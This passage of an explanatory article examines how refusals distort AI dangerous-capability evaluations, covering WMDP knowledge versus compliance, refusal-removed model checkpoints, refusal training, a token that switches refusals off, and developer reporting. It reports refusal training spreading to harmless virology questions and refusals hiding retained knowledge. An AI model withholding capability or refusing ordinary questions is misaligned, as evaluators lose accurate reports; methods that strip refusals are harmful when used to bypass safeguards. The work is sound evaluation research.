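In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, the same team (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results from both before and after safety measures are applied. An accompanying article, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, uses separate thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which it describes as arbitrary and purely illustrative. Of the two models above, only Llama 3.1 70B would cross both.

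Guessing also inflates the product. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score 25% on WMDP by chance, so its estimate would be 0.25. The edited 1B Llama's estimate for cybersecurity is barely higher, at 0.36 × 0.71 = 0.26.

### Whether the product measures dangerous help

The product is meant to estimate how often a model would give a correct answer to a dangerous request. Even if both numbers came from the same questions, it would be exact only if knowing an answer and being willing to give it were unrelated. For example, a model might know the answers to 80 of 100 baking questions and be willing to answer 50 of them. The product is 0.40, or 40 correct answers, but the model would give only 30 if it knew the answers to all 50 questions it refused, and 50 if it refused the 20 it didn't know and 30 others.

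This uncertainty is largest for models that refuse some requests and answer others. For Llama 3.1 70B as released, the true figure for biology could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.39, even if both measurements were perfect. The uncertainty almost disappears once a model's refusals are removed, because a model that complies with every request answers correctly whenever it can.

However, the two numbers come from different questions, and that problem remains after editing. WMDP's questions are mostly harmless, and the compliance requests are openly harmful. (The team's online summary describes the biology requests as rephrased WMDP questions, which would bring the two sets closer together, but the paper has a more detailed account in which an AI model generated them from a list of topics.)

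As released, Llama 3.1 8B complied with almost none of the harmful requests in any subject, but it refused only about 10% of WMDP questions when Epifantsev and colleagues asked them without the answer options.

Dombrowski and colleagues concede that their measure is only a proxy and that it may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. This seems plausible, because the most dangerous details are probably rarer in public text than textbook facts and may require skills that a multiple-choice test does not measure.

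Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B chose the right multiple-choice answer about as often on the WMDP questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused. If the refused questions are the more sensitive ones, this is a little evidence that the model's knowledge does not decrease as sensitivity rises. But WMDP leaves out the most sensitive questions, so the comparison does not cover the material that matters most.

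The multiple-choice format probably inflates the estimate too. Replacing the multiple-choice score with the cloze score that O'Brien and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would lower the edited model's estimate from 0.73 to about 0.45. Its compliance would still be 98%, so most of the gap between the released and edited models would remain.

A direct test would have experts check a model's replies to realistic dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark and noted that publishing one could be a security risk.

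### Willingness and knowledge

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that Meta's safety measures mainly reduce compliance and do not affect dangerous capabilities. The edited checkpoints are the best support for this. They rank the four answer letters about as well as the released models do, and the editing involved no training on biology, so the released models must already have had that knowledge. Yet editing raised compliance with the biology requests from 0% to 98% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 20% to 100% for Qwen2.5 32B. This is strong evidence that a safety-tuned model's refusals are a poor guide to its knowledge.

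The researchers caution that the result may not apply to all models. They studied only two families, and the models had ordinary safeguards such as supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Models with safeguards designed to withstand tampering might show a smaller gap, although the researchers note that other work has found such safeguards fairly brittle.

The claim that safety training left knowledge untouched also needs a comparison with the model before safety training. For example, a model might be able to answer 90 of 100 baking questions after pretraining. Safety training then erases ten of those answers and also teaches the model to refuse. Researchers remove the refusals, but this does not bring the ten answers back. The model scores 80 both before and after the removal, so comparing only those two scores would miss the loss.

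Dombrowski and colleagues did not test any base checkpoints, which are needed to reveal the loss. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) includes scores for Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the Llama 3.1 8B model they tested. The base checkpoint scored 71.2% on WMDP-Bio and the Instruct version scored 71.3%. Their cybersecurity scores were 45.3% and 46.7%, a difference smaller than its standard error. If Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 8B had a similar effect, neither safety training nor the removal of refusals changed that model's score much. The OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 pairs also showed no large loss from instruction tuning.

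Testing the base checkpoints would also show how often the models complied with harmful requests before safety training. They may not always have done so, since *Base LLMs refuse too* reports some refusals by base models from three families. Measuring this for the Llama and Qwen models would take extra work because the toolkit is designed for chat models and might have to be adapted. Without that measurement, it is unknown how much of the rise in compliance comes from undoing safety training. An edited model that answers 98% of harmful requests may be more compliant than its base checkpoint was.

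## The same questions with and without answer options

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen models, the knowledge scores came from one set of questions and the compliance rates from another. Epifantsev and colleagues avoided this mismatch by asking every WMDP question both with and without its four answer options. They tested two safety-tuned models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

Some questions only make sense with the answer options shown. For example, "Which of the following spices turns paella yellow?" would have to become "What spice turns paella yellow?" The researchers reworded 830 of the 3,668 questions this way and left the rest unchanged.

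In the multiple-choice version, the researchers asked the models for only a letter and counted any other first token as a refusal. In the open-ended version, they asked the models to answer as accurately as possible. They collected ten open-ended replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, each up to 256 tokens long, and searched them for phrases such as "I cannot".

Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open-ended replies (10.1%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). In multiple choice, both models almost never refused.

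### Correct letters on refused questions

A model might refuse a question because it doesn't know the answer. If that were common, Llama would do worse on the multiple-choice versions of questions it refuses in open-ended form. To check, Epifantsev and colleagues sorted the questions by how many of Llama's ten open-ended replies to each were refusals: none, one to five, or six to ten.

Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same in all three groups. In several subjects, it did at least as well on the questions it mostly refused as on those it never refused. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between the number of refusals and choosing the right letter. Llama's refusals therefore did not show that it lacked the knowledge to pick out the answer, nor could one tell from a correct choice whether it would answer the same question without the options.

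The analysis could still have missed a modest difference between the groups. Llama got 154 of the mostly refused questions right in multiple choice, so that group probably had a few hundred questions, and at that size a 5-point gap could be due to chance. There is less evidence from Qwen, since the analysis included only 67 refused questions, 40 of which it got right in multiple choice.

### How the model settles on a letter

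A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. To follow an answer or a refusal as it formed, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer.

To track refusals, the researchers used the probability of the token that usually begins one. We can call this probability the refusal signal. For Llama, the token is "I", which began 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies.

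When the questions were multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The rise looked the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version of the question. In the open-ended version, the refusal signal grew more gradually, over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen.

The multiple-choice prompt seems to keep Llama's refusal from starting at all, rather than letting it start and then be overridden by the answer letter. On open-ended questions, the refusal signal starts to grow at layer 11, which is earlier than the letter emerges in multiple choice. On multiple-choice questions, the refusal signal stays near zero at every layer. However, the researchers trained a separate lens on multiple-choice prompts, which nearly always lead to a letter, so that lens may be poor at detecting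 a faint refusal signal in the early layers.

A second measurement did not depend on the lens. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers, then measured how closely each question's activity matched it. On their scale, 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match. These are the results for Llama at layer 11:

| Prompt | Match with the refusal pattern |
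|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

On this measure, the questions that Llama mostly refuses look almost like harmless prompts in multiple-choice form. Even in open-ended form, they are much closer to harmless prompts than to harmful ones, as one would expect from a test that leaves out the most sensitive material. The Qwen results point in the same direction but are close to zero for both forms, and the researchers treat them as only suggestive.

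Cancelling the refusal pattern in Llama barely changed the letter probabilities. This may help explain why WMDP scores stayed steady when Dombrowski and colleagues edited refusals out of their models. If multiple-choice questions hardly trigger the refusal process, removing it should have little effect on the score.

These measurements show that the answer letter and the refusal don't appear together, but they don't show that one suppresses the other. To test this, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the components that move information between different parts of a prompt. They then tested the altered model on questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form and got right in multiple choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the refusal signal rose from about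 0.008 to 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little.

This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small, and the correct letter was still far more likely than a refusal. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other tokens had to gain whatever the correct letter lost, and about a third of that went to the refusal token. Disabling random heads did not lower the letter's probability, so that comparison can't show how much of the refusal token's gain would have followed from any drop in the letter's probability.

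The result also did not hold in Qwen, where the refusal signal stayed near zero. Even in Llama, the signal did not return when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) called for only a letter as the answer.

### The instruction to reply with one letter

Unlike the open-ended prompt, the multiple-choice prompt lists answer options and demands a single letter. To separate the effects of these two differences, Epifantsev and colleagues took the 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice. They kept the options in every prompt and changed only the instructions.

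When the prompt included the answer options but no instructions, the refusal signal was about 0.5. Adding a sentence explaining that the question was multiple-choice made little difference (0.34 to 0.52). When the researchers also told the model to reply with only a letter, the signal dropped to about 0.05 and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. The drop was similar for three wordings of the instruction, and it did not matter whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen also gave no clear letter answer until the prompt included an instruction to give one.

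Most of the effect of multiple choice on refusals therefore comes from the instruction to answer with a letter. The options may contribute a little, since Llama had refused each of these questions in at least six of its ten open-ended replies. An instruction to answer an open-ended question in one word might also reduce refusals, but the experiment did not test this.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024 on survey questions about public issues. Chat models generally refused less often when they were told more strictly to answer with a letter. Unlike the other five models, Llama2-7b-Chat did not refuse most often under the loosest instruction. It also had the highest refusal rate of the six, at 51.4%.

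### Questions with no right option

An instruction to answer with a letter can also override a model's judgment when no safety issue is involved. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 with the options 5 and 7, and told them to respond only with A or B. The researchers counted how often a model said that neither option was right or gave the correct answer instead.

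Their study includes base checkpoints, which Epifantsev and colleagues did not test:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned or aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% after instruction tuning, 100% after further alignment training |

All of these models could do the arithmetic, scoring at least 86% when one of the two options was correct. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the WMDP experiment, never rejected both options when both were wrong.

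In most of these pairs, tuning made the model more likely to pick a letter, whether or not it was right. But a base checkpoint has had little or no training in following instructions, so it may score high because it ignores the demand for a letter and writes out the true sum, not necessarily because it has better judgment. DeepSeekMath also shows that more post-training does not always make a model more likely to follow instructions.

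In one of the tests by Góral and colleagues, removing the instruction raised the share of responses that rejected the options or gave the true answer from 9% to 84%.

Models can still object when told to answer with a letter. Góral and colleagues also wrote 50 questions, many about household safety, in which both options were wrong or unsafe. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B rejected both options 80% to 96% of the time, and 60% to 82% of the time when the prompt also insisted that they choose one. The mildness of WMDP's questions may therefore partly explain why models almost never refuse them.

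These results suggest that instruction tuning is much of the reason models follow the instruction to answer with a letter, but wrong sums are very different from hazardous biology. Without WMDP results for base checkpoints, it is unknown which stage of training led the models to refuse open-ended questions or to stop refusing when the questions were multiple choice.

### Format effects on other tests

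Answer options change scores on many other tests, raising some and lowering others. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked five models 220 questions with and without options. Higher scores on the first three tests in the table mean safer behavior, while the other two tests measure knowledge.

| Test | With options | Without options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
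| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The safety scores all rose by about 5 to 20 points, while the MMLU score fell. No fixed correction could convert scores from one format to the other. None of the five tests measures hazardous knowledge, and Gringras says it is unclear whether tests that do would shift in the same way.

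Part of each gap may come from the grading, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the written ones. Three of the 50 MMLU questions still referred to the removed answer options. Excluding those three questions shrank the gap between the formats from 8.8 points to 6.0 in the runs that queried the models directly.

Epifantsev and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases, which Gringras also gives reason to treat with caution. He used an AI judge, and four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated if he had used keywords instead. A phrase search might count "I can't be certain, but probably saffron" as a refusal, and would count a deliberately vague reply as an answer. Moderate errors couldn't explain the gap between Llama's 10% refusal rate and its near-zero rate in multiple choice, but Qwen's 1.3% is less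 certain.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Llama's correct letter choices on questions it refuses to answer without options show that it can recognize the right answers, but not whether it could write them out if it didn't refuse.

Suppose the options for the paella question are saffron, cinnamon, cloves and black pepper. Someone who has never heard of saffron could still choose it, knowing that the other three are brown or black, but could not name it without the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the distinction more formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A model has to generate a member of the set of correct answers when it has no options, but with options it only has to separate a correct answer from a few wrong ones.

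Guessing widens the gap. If a model recognizes a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its score on four-option questions is:

score = k + (1 − k)/4

Solving for k gives (4 × score − 1)/3. Llama 3.1 8B scores 73% on WMDP-Bio, so by this formula it recognizes about 64% of the answers, some of them through elimination or clues in the wording.

Using the options can still take real knowledge, as it would for the baker who picked the only true statement about bread. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, includes an example where the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could infer from these that the missing question is probably about recycling.

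*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 31.3 points lower without the options, and the gap between small and large models was wider. An equal drop on WMDP-Bio would take Llama 3.1 8B from 73% to about 42%, although medical exams are only a rough guide to how WMDP-Bio scores would change.

A raw drop like this can overstate the difference, because some questions have several defensible answers once the options are gone. Chandak and colleagues had people check which questions in two difficult exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, were specific enough to stand alone and had a single answer, and fewer than half passed. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that passed, accuracy still fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model scored 60%.

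WMDP-Bio questions may be easier to convert to a format without answer options. For their cloze version, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model identify which questions could be answered without the options, and 85% remained. This check was looser because it did not require each question to have only one correct answer.

Cloze scoring hides the options from the model, but the scorer still supplies the candidate answers, so it does not measure whether the model can produce an answer itself. Chandak and colleagues compared several scoring methods with a reliable check of whether a model's written answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26 and cloze scoring 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that check and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mathematics problems usually take several steps to solve, so cloze scoring may do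 better on factual questions.

A model can also fail to write an answer that it could recognize. *Inside-Out* tested models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. In the most extreme cases, 9% of the questions, a model ranked the correct answer first but never wrote it. Judged by a classifier that read their internal activity, the models knew 40% more on average than their output probabilities revealed. The gap was 57% for a Gemma model but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model in the WMDP experiment. A model may therefore know the answer to an open-ended question that it gets wrong, and choosing the correct letter doesn't prove that it could state the answer.

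The WMDP experiment doesn't show how large the gap is for hazardous knowledge, because Epifantsev and colleagues checked the open-ended replies for refusals, not correctness. Llama refused about 10% of the time, but the accuracy of its other replies is unknown. To find out what Llama could state on the questions it refuses, researchers would have to give those questions, without options, to a checkpoint with refusal removed and grade the replies.

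Written answers have become easier to grade. Chandak and colleagues found that recent AI models, when given the correct answer, judged written replies almost as consistently as two people did. Developers have also begun to convert their tests. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about errors in laboratory protocols into short-answer questions, which it describes as harder and more realistic.

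## A model trained to refuse that scores two percent

Ordinary chat models almost never refuse WMDP's questions when the prompt asks for a letter, so refusals usually have little effect on multiple-choice scores. But in *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained five chat models to refuse questions about hazardous biology, and the WMDP-Bio score of one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, far below the about 25% expected from random guessing.

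The NAVER AI Lab researchers started from checkpoints that could already follow instructions. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions based on a collection of biology texts published with WMDP, then trained the five models to refuse such questions. To keep the models useful, they mixed in about 7,000 ordinary conversations, common-sense questions and school science questions with normal answers. Because the refusal examples were multiple-choice questions, the models learned to refuse in a format that normally suppresses refusals.

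Lee and colleagues then used generated-answer scoring. The prompt contained a question and its four options and ended with "Answer:", and the model wrote up to 64 tokens. A program searched the reply for 16 phrases such as "I'm sorry" and recorded a refusal if it found one. Otherwise, it looked for a letter from A to D near the start of the reply.

| Model | WMDP-Bio: original → refusal-trained | MMLU: original → refusal-trained |
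|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% → 1.9% | 79.7% → 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% → 1.8% | 75.8% → 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6% → 5.0% | 63.9% → 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8% → 5.8% | 71.9% → 42.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% → 7.5% | 73.2% → 59.5% |

The scores after training are averages of three runs. "MMLU" here covers only biology, virology and the subjects outside science and mathematics.

A model that had lost all its biology knowledge but still picked a letter every time would score about 25%. Qwen2.5-14B scored close to that, 22.9%, after unlearning with RMU. A score of 1.9% means the refusal-trained version hardly ever picked a letter. If it was at least as accurate as random guessing on the questions it answered, it answered at most 8% of the test.

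A model can also score below 25% without refusing. The researchers tried NPO, an unlearning method that makes hazardous text less probable, and it left Phi-4-14B with 18.7% on WMDP-Bio and 16.8% on MMLU. A model that scores this low on general knowledge has probably lost much of its ability to answer questions. Researchers therefore need to count refusals to tell whether a model is refusing or broken.

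The drop in MMLU scores shows that the refusals spread to harmless questions. In one comparison, the refusal-trained Qwen2.5-14B refused 97 of MMLU's 166 virology questions. This side effect varied a lot between runs. Lee and colleagues combine safety on WMDP-Bio and accuracy on virology into one score between 0 and 1, which had a standard deviation of 0.35 across the three runs. All three runs scored close to zero on WMDP-Bio, so most of the variation must have come from virology.

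### How much a refusal rate can hide

If refusals count as errors, the measured score depends on how often a model answers and how often its answers are right:

measured accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered questions

For example, a model might refuse 60 of 100 baking questions and get 30 of the other 40 right. Its measured accuracy is 30%, even though it got 75% of the questions it answered right.

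Its true accuracy is the share it would get right if it answered everything. That also depends on the refused questions:

true accuracy = measured accuracy + refusal rate × accuracy on refused questions

Nobody has seen the model's answers to the refused questions, so its accuracy on them could be anything from 0 to 1. Without further evidence, all we know is that:

measured accuracy ≤ true accuracy ≤ measured accuracy + refusal rate

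The baking model's true accuracy is between 30% and 90%. Dividing its measured accuracy by the share of questions it answered gives 75%, but this is correct only if the model would have been equally accurate on the questions it refused.

The lower limit is slightly too low for a four-option test, because even if the model knew none of the 60 refused answers, it would guess about 15 of them correctly and score about 45%.

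### Withheld answers and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP-Bio without the answer options. The models wrote up to 256 tokens. The researchers identified refusals with the same phrase search and used another language model to compare the remaining replies with the correct answers. They retrained the refusing model for this test with open-ended refusals, so it is not the checkpoint that scored 1.9%. They tested each version once.

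| Version | Correct | Refused | Incorrect | Correct among answered | Possible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 43% | 42.7–43.2% |
| Refusal-trained | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 37% | 2.0–96.7% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 8% | 8.4–8.8% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The refusal-trained and NPO versions scored almost the same, but the refusal-trained version refused nearly every question, while the NPO version answered all of them and was nearly always wrong.

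When the refusal-trained version answered, it was right 37% of the time, not far below the original's 43%. This suggests that the model still had the knowledge after refusal training. If the training had removed it, the few answers the model gave should have been mostly wrong, as they were after unlearning.

Refusals can't explain the low RMU score, because they could have lowered it by at most 0.4 points. Unlearning had damaged the model's ability to state the answers. It also lowered accuracy on harmless virology questions from 34.3% to 24.7%, again without refusals. But the knowledge may not have been deleted, since later training can sometimes bring unlearned knowledge back.

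The 37% is based on too few answers to prove withholding. The percentages correspond to about 68 answered questions out of 1,273, with 25 right. The 95% interval is about 25% to 48%, which includes the original model's accuracy and excludes RMU's.

A bigger problem is that the questions the model answered may have been easier than the ones it refused. The original model got only 25.4% right on 142 questions whose correct answers AI judges considered especially hazardous, compared with 42.7% overall. If refusal training made the model refuse these harder questions and answer some of the easier ones, 37% would overstate how much knowledge it retained.

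The virology results show how this could happen. The refusal-trained version refused 48.2% of those questions and got about 42% of the rest right, while the original got 34.3% of the whole set right. Refusal training is unlikely to have taught it any virology. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the model may also have tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong. A fairer test would compare the original and refusal-trained versions on the same 68 WMDP-Bio questions.

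The range of 2.0% to 96.7% can be narrowed. Training a model to refuse doesn't teach it new answers, so its true accuracy is unlikely to be much higher than the original model's 43%. The lower end is harder to rule out, because the model could have lost the knowledge needed to answer any of the 1,205 questions it refused.

### Accuracy when a special token switches off refusals

The researchers used plain refusal training only as a comparison for their own method, Token Inoculation, which aims to stop refusals from spreading to harmless questions. The method also lets them measure what a refusing model knows, because a special token can switch the refusals off.

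The method has two stages. First, the model continues pretraining on 5,000 documents from the hazardous-biology collection and 10,000 general ones. A program scores each sentence in the biology documents for hazard and puts the special token before the roughly 40% that score above a threshold. Second, the model trains on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with the token just before the answer, and on refusals to some of the same questions without the token. If the toy volcano question were one of these, the model would learn to answer "B" after the token and to refuse without it.

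In normal use, the token is absent, so the model refuses. The method assumes that the company running the model keeps control of the token and the weights. Qwen2.5-14B refused slightly more often when users typed the token into their questions.

Lee and colleagues tested three of the models on WMDP-Bio in a chat format, with and without the token. In this format, the original Llama model scored 2 points lower than in the first table.

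| Model | Original score | Score without token | Refused without token | Correct among answered | Score with token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 10.1% | 86.3% | 74% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.8% | 17.6% | 78.1% | 80% | 70.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 9.9% | 85.0% | 66% | 72.9% |

With the token, the models refused at most 2.3% of questions and scored within 3 points of the original models. Their very low scores without it therefore came from refusals, not missing knowledge.

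The table also shows that scoring only the answered questions underestimated the score with the token by 6 or 7 points for Qwen and Phi and overestimated it by almost 10 points for Llama. This estimate was much closer than the raw score, but no standard correction would fix it because the errors went in both directions.

However, these models were also trained on hazardous answers. That training may have preserved knowledge that refusal training alone would have weakened, or taught the models something new. Their scores with the token therefore can't show how much the model trained only to refuse still knew.

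A later experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers gave an open-ended version of their model an extra round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around refusals. Afterwards, it answered 1.3% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly without the token and 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7%, so the extra training left its ability to state the answers largely intact. After the same extra round, the plainly refusal-trained model scored 0.6% without the token and 0.5% with it. The token had no function in that model, so these scores don't show whether it knew the answers.

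The researchers also found signs that knowledge helps a model refuse more precisely. They varied the share of correct answers in the training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that scored higher with the token were generally better at refusing WMDP-Bio questions without also refusing virology questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs.

### Usable detail in wrong answers

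When a test question has no answer options, a reply can be wrong and still contain dangerous information. As a harmless analogy, a model asked for the best flour for a particular loaf could name the wrong one and still give a workable oven temperature and baking time.

Lee and colleagues used three AI judges to check every open-ended WMDP-Bio reply for procedures, quantities or other specifics that could contribute to a biological hazard. They counted a reply if at least one judge flagged it. The last column covers the 142 especially hazardous questions.

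| Version | Flagged replies, all questions | Flagged replies, 142 hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 88.7% |
| Refusal-trained | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Token Inoculation, without the token | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 13.8% | 38.7% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 16.9% | 39.4% |

On the 142 questions, the NPO version answered correctly only 0.7% of the time, so nearly all of its flagged replies were wrong answers. A low score on an open-ended test is therefore weak evidence that a model's replies are harmless.

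The judges did not see the correct answers, so they could flag a reply whose details were false. A confident but false procedure might waste an attacker's time. Counting a reply when at least one judge flagged it also raises the totals. The figures are therefore better for comparing the versions than for estimating how many replies would help someone.

### Scores that separate refusals from errors

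The simplest remedy is to report the refusal rate next to the score, so readers can work out the range of possible accuracy. *Beam Model Technical Report* does this for World-Class Biology, a test with written answers. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, scored 37.9% and refused 4.9% of the time, so its true accuracy is between 37.9% and 42.8%.

With more refusals, the range can become too wide to be useful. *RefusalBench* tested 19 leading models on identical biological research prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It attributes much of the difference to the services people use to reach the models. A refusal that comes from a filter outside the model is not evidence of what the model knows.

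Another remedy is to score only the questions a model answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues use this as the main measure in *BioSecBench-Function*, which tests how well AI agents interpret biological data. They argue that a model can only demonstrate ability on tasks it attempts and that refusing is sometimes the right response. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on attempted tasks, with 50.3%. When refusals counted as failures, it dropped to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 led with 44.1%.

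Opus 5 refused 17% of its attempts and Grok 4.6 under 1%. Opus 5 would have caught up by succeeding on only about a tenth of those it refused, but nobody knows whether it would have. Refusing hard tasks can also raise a model's score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on one category with one set of agent software and 58% with another, because with the first it refused tasks that it attempted and failed with the second. The researchers conclude that refusals distort the comparison in a way they can't correct.

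Evaluators handle refusals differently on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to select every correct statement from a list and gives credit only for an exact match. The Beam researchers did not tally refusals on this test, so a refusal was scored as a wrong answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, tallies refusals and publishes "refusal-corrected" scores, which cover only answered questions.

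SecureBio also warns readers when a corrected score rests on few answers. Its charts fade out any model that refused more than 25% of a test and add a warning sign if the model refused more than 90%. On SecureBio's related test of practical work with human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7%, but Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the test.

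Even a careful count of refusals can mislead if some of them contain answers. When SecureBio gave the GPT-5.5 version protein-design tasks, it sometimes said it couldn't help and then supplied much of what the task required. In one task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned points. The formula gives every refusal a zero, so it fails in such cases. The phrase search in *Mark, Don't Erase* could miss correct answers in the same way. Grading each reply separately for refusal and correctness would solve this.

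LAB-Bench, the biology research test, also lets models decline, but for lack of information. Its literature questions include an option for having too little information to answer, as described in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024). *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports LAB-Bench results as coverage (the share of questions answered), precision (the share of those answers that are right) and accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly). Abstentions count as incorrect, so accuracy equals coverage times precision, as it does with refusals.

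Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 25.4% of the questions about biological databases and got 50.6% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 12.8%. GPT-4o got a smaller share of its answers right, 42.8%, but it answered 46.7% of the questions, so its overall accuracy was higher, at 20.0%. A model that abstains because it lacks information would probably do badly on the questions it skipped, so its true accuracy is probably close to its measured accuracy. A model that refuses for safety reasons may know the answers, so its true accuracy could be much higher than measured.

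*LABBench2* reports only accuracy, so refusals would be hard to distinguish from mistakes unless graders also recorded them.

Letter-likelihood scoring avoids the problem by ruling out refusals. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to test whether unlearning has worked on WMDP. Comparing the refusal-trained Qwen2.5-14B with the original this way would also take little compute.

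The method requires access to those probabilities, which companies often withhold for closed models. It also shows only whether a model can recognize the right answer, so it can't replace tests with written answers.

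## What developers report before and after safety training

Companies seldom share the base checkpoints or helpful-only versions of their commercial models, so outside researchers can rarely run these comparisons. They have to rely on system cards (also called model cards), the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

To interpret a score in a system card, a reader needs to know which version of the model was tested. It may have been the finished product, including any filters that block dangerous questions before they reach the model; the same checkpoint without the filters, which can still refuse because of its training; or a helpful-only model. All three could have the same knowledge and still get very different scores on a test with written answers.

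### OpenAI's o1 and other models of its time

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was an early case of a developer publishing results from both before and after safety measures. According to Bowen and colleagues, the card gave specific scores for both versions on chemical and biological tasks and described the methods. They reviewed six developers' documents in early 2025 and found no other that did this.

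Google reported dangerous-capability tests only for safety-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5. It said the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no rates, so readers could not tell how much refusals had lowered the model's scores. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without saying how often they refused, and did not report results for the released versions. Meta said it ran some of its cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

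Bowen and colleagues also ran their own tests on o1 and three other closed models. They had no access to the models' versions from before safety training, so they measured knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the released models almost never refused to answer. To measure compliance, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as openly dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

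| Model | WMDP-Chem accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o knew about equally much by this measure, but o1 refused far more. If the 39 requests had been a knowledge test on which refusals counted as errors, o1 could have scored at most 15% and GPT-4o at most 50%, whatever they knew. The gap in compliance is too large to be chance, even with so few requests, because its standard error is only about 10 points.

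### A zero from refusals and a zero from inability

Refusals reduced one of gpt-oss-120b's scores to zero in OpenAI's tests. Because gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, OpenAI wanted to know before the release what it could do if someone altered it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the default models unless it notes otherwise, and adds biology and cybersecurity results for versions that OpenAI deliberately trained to be more dangerous.

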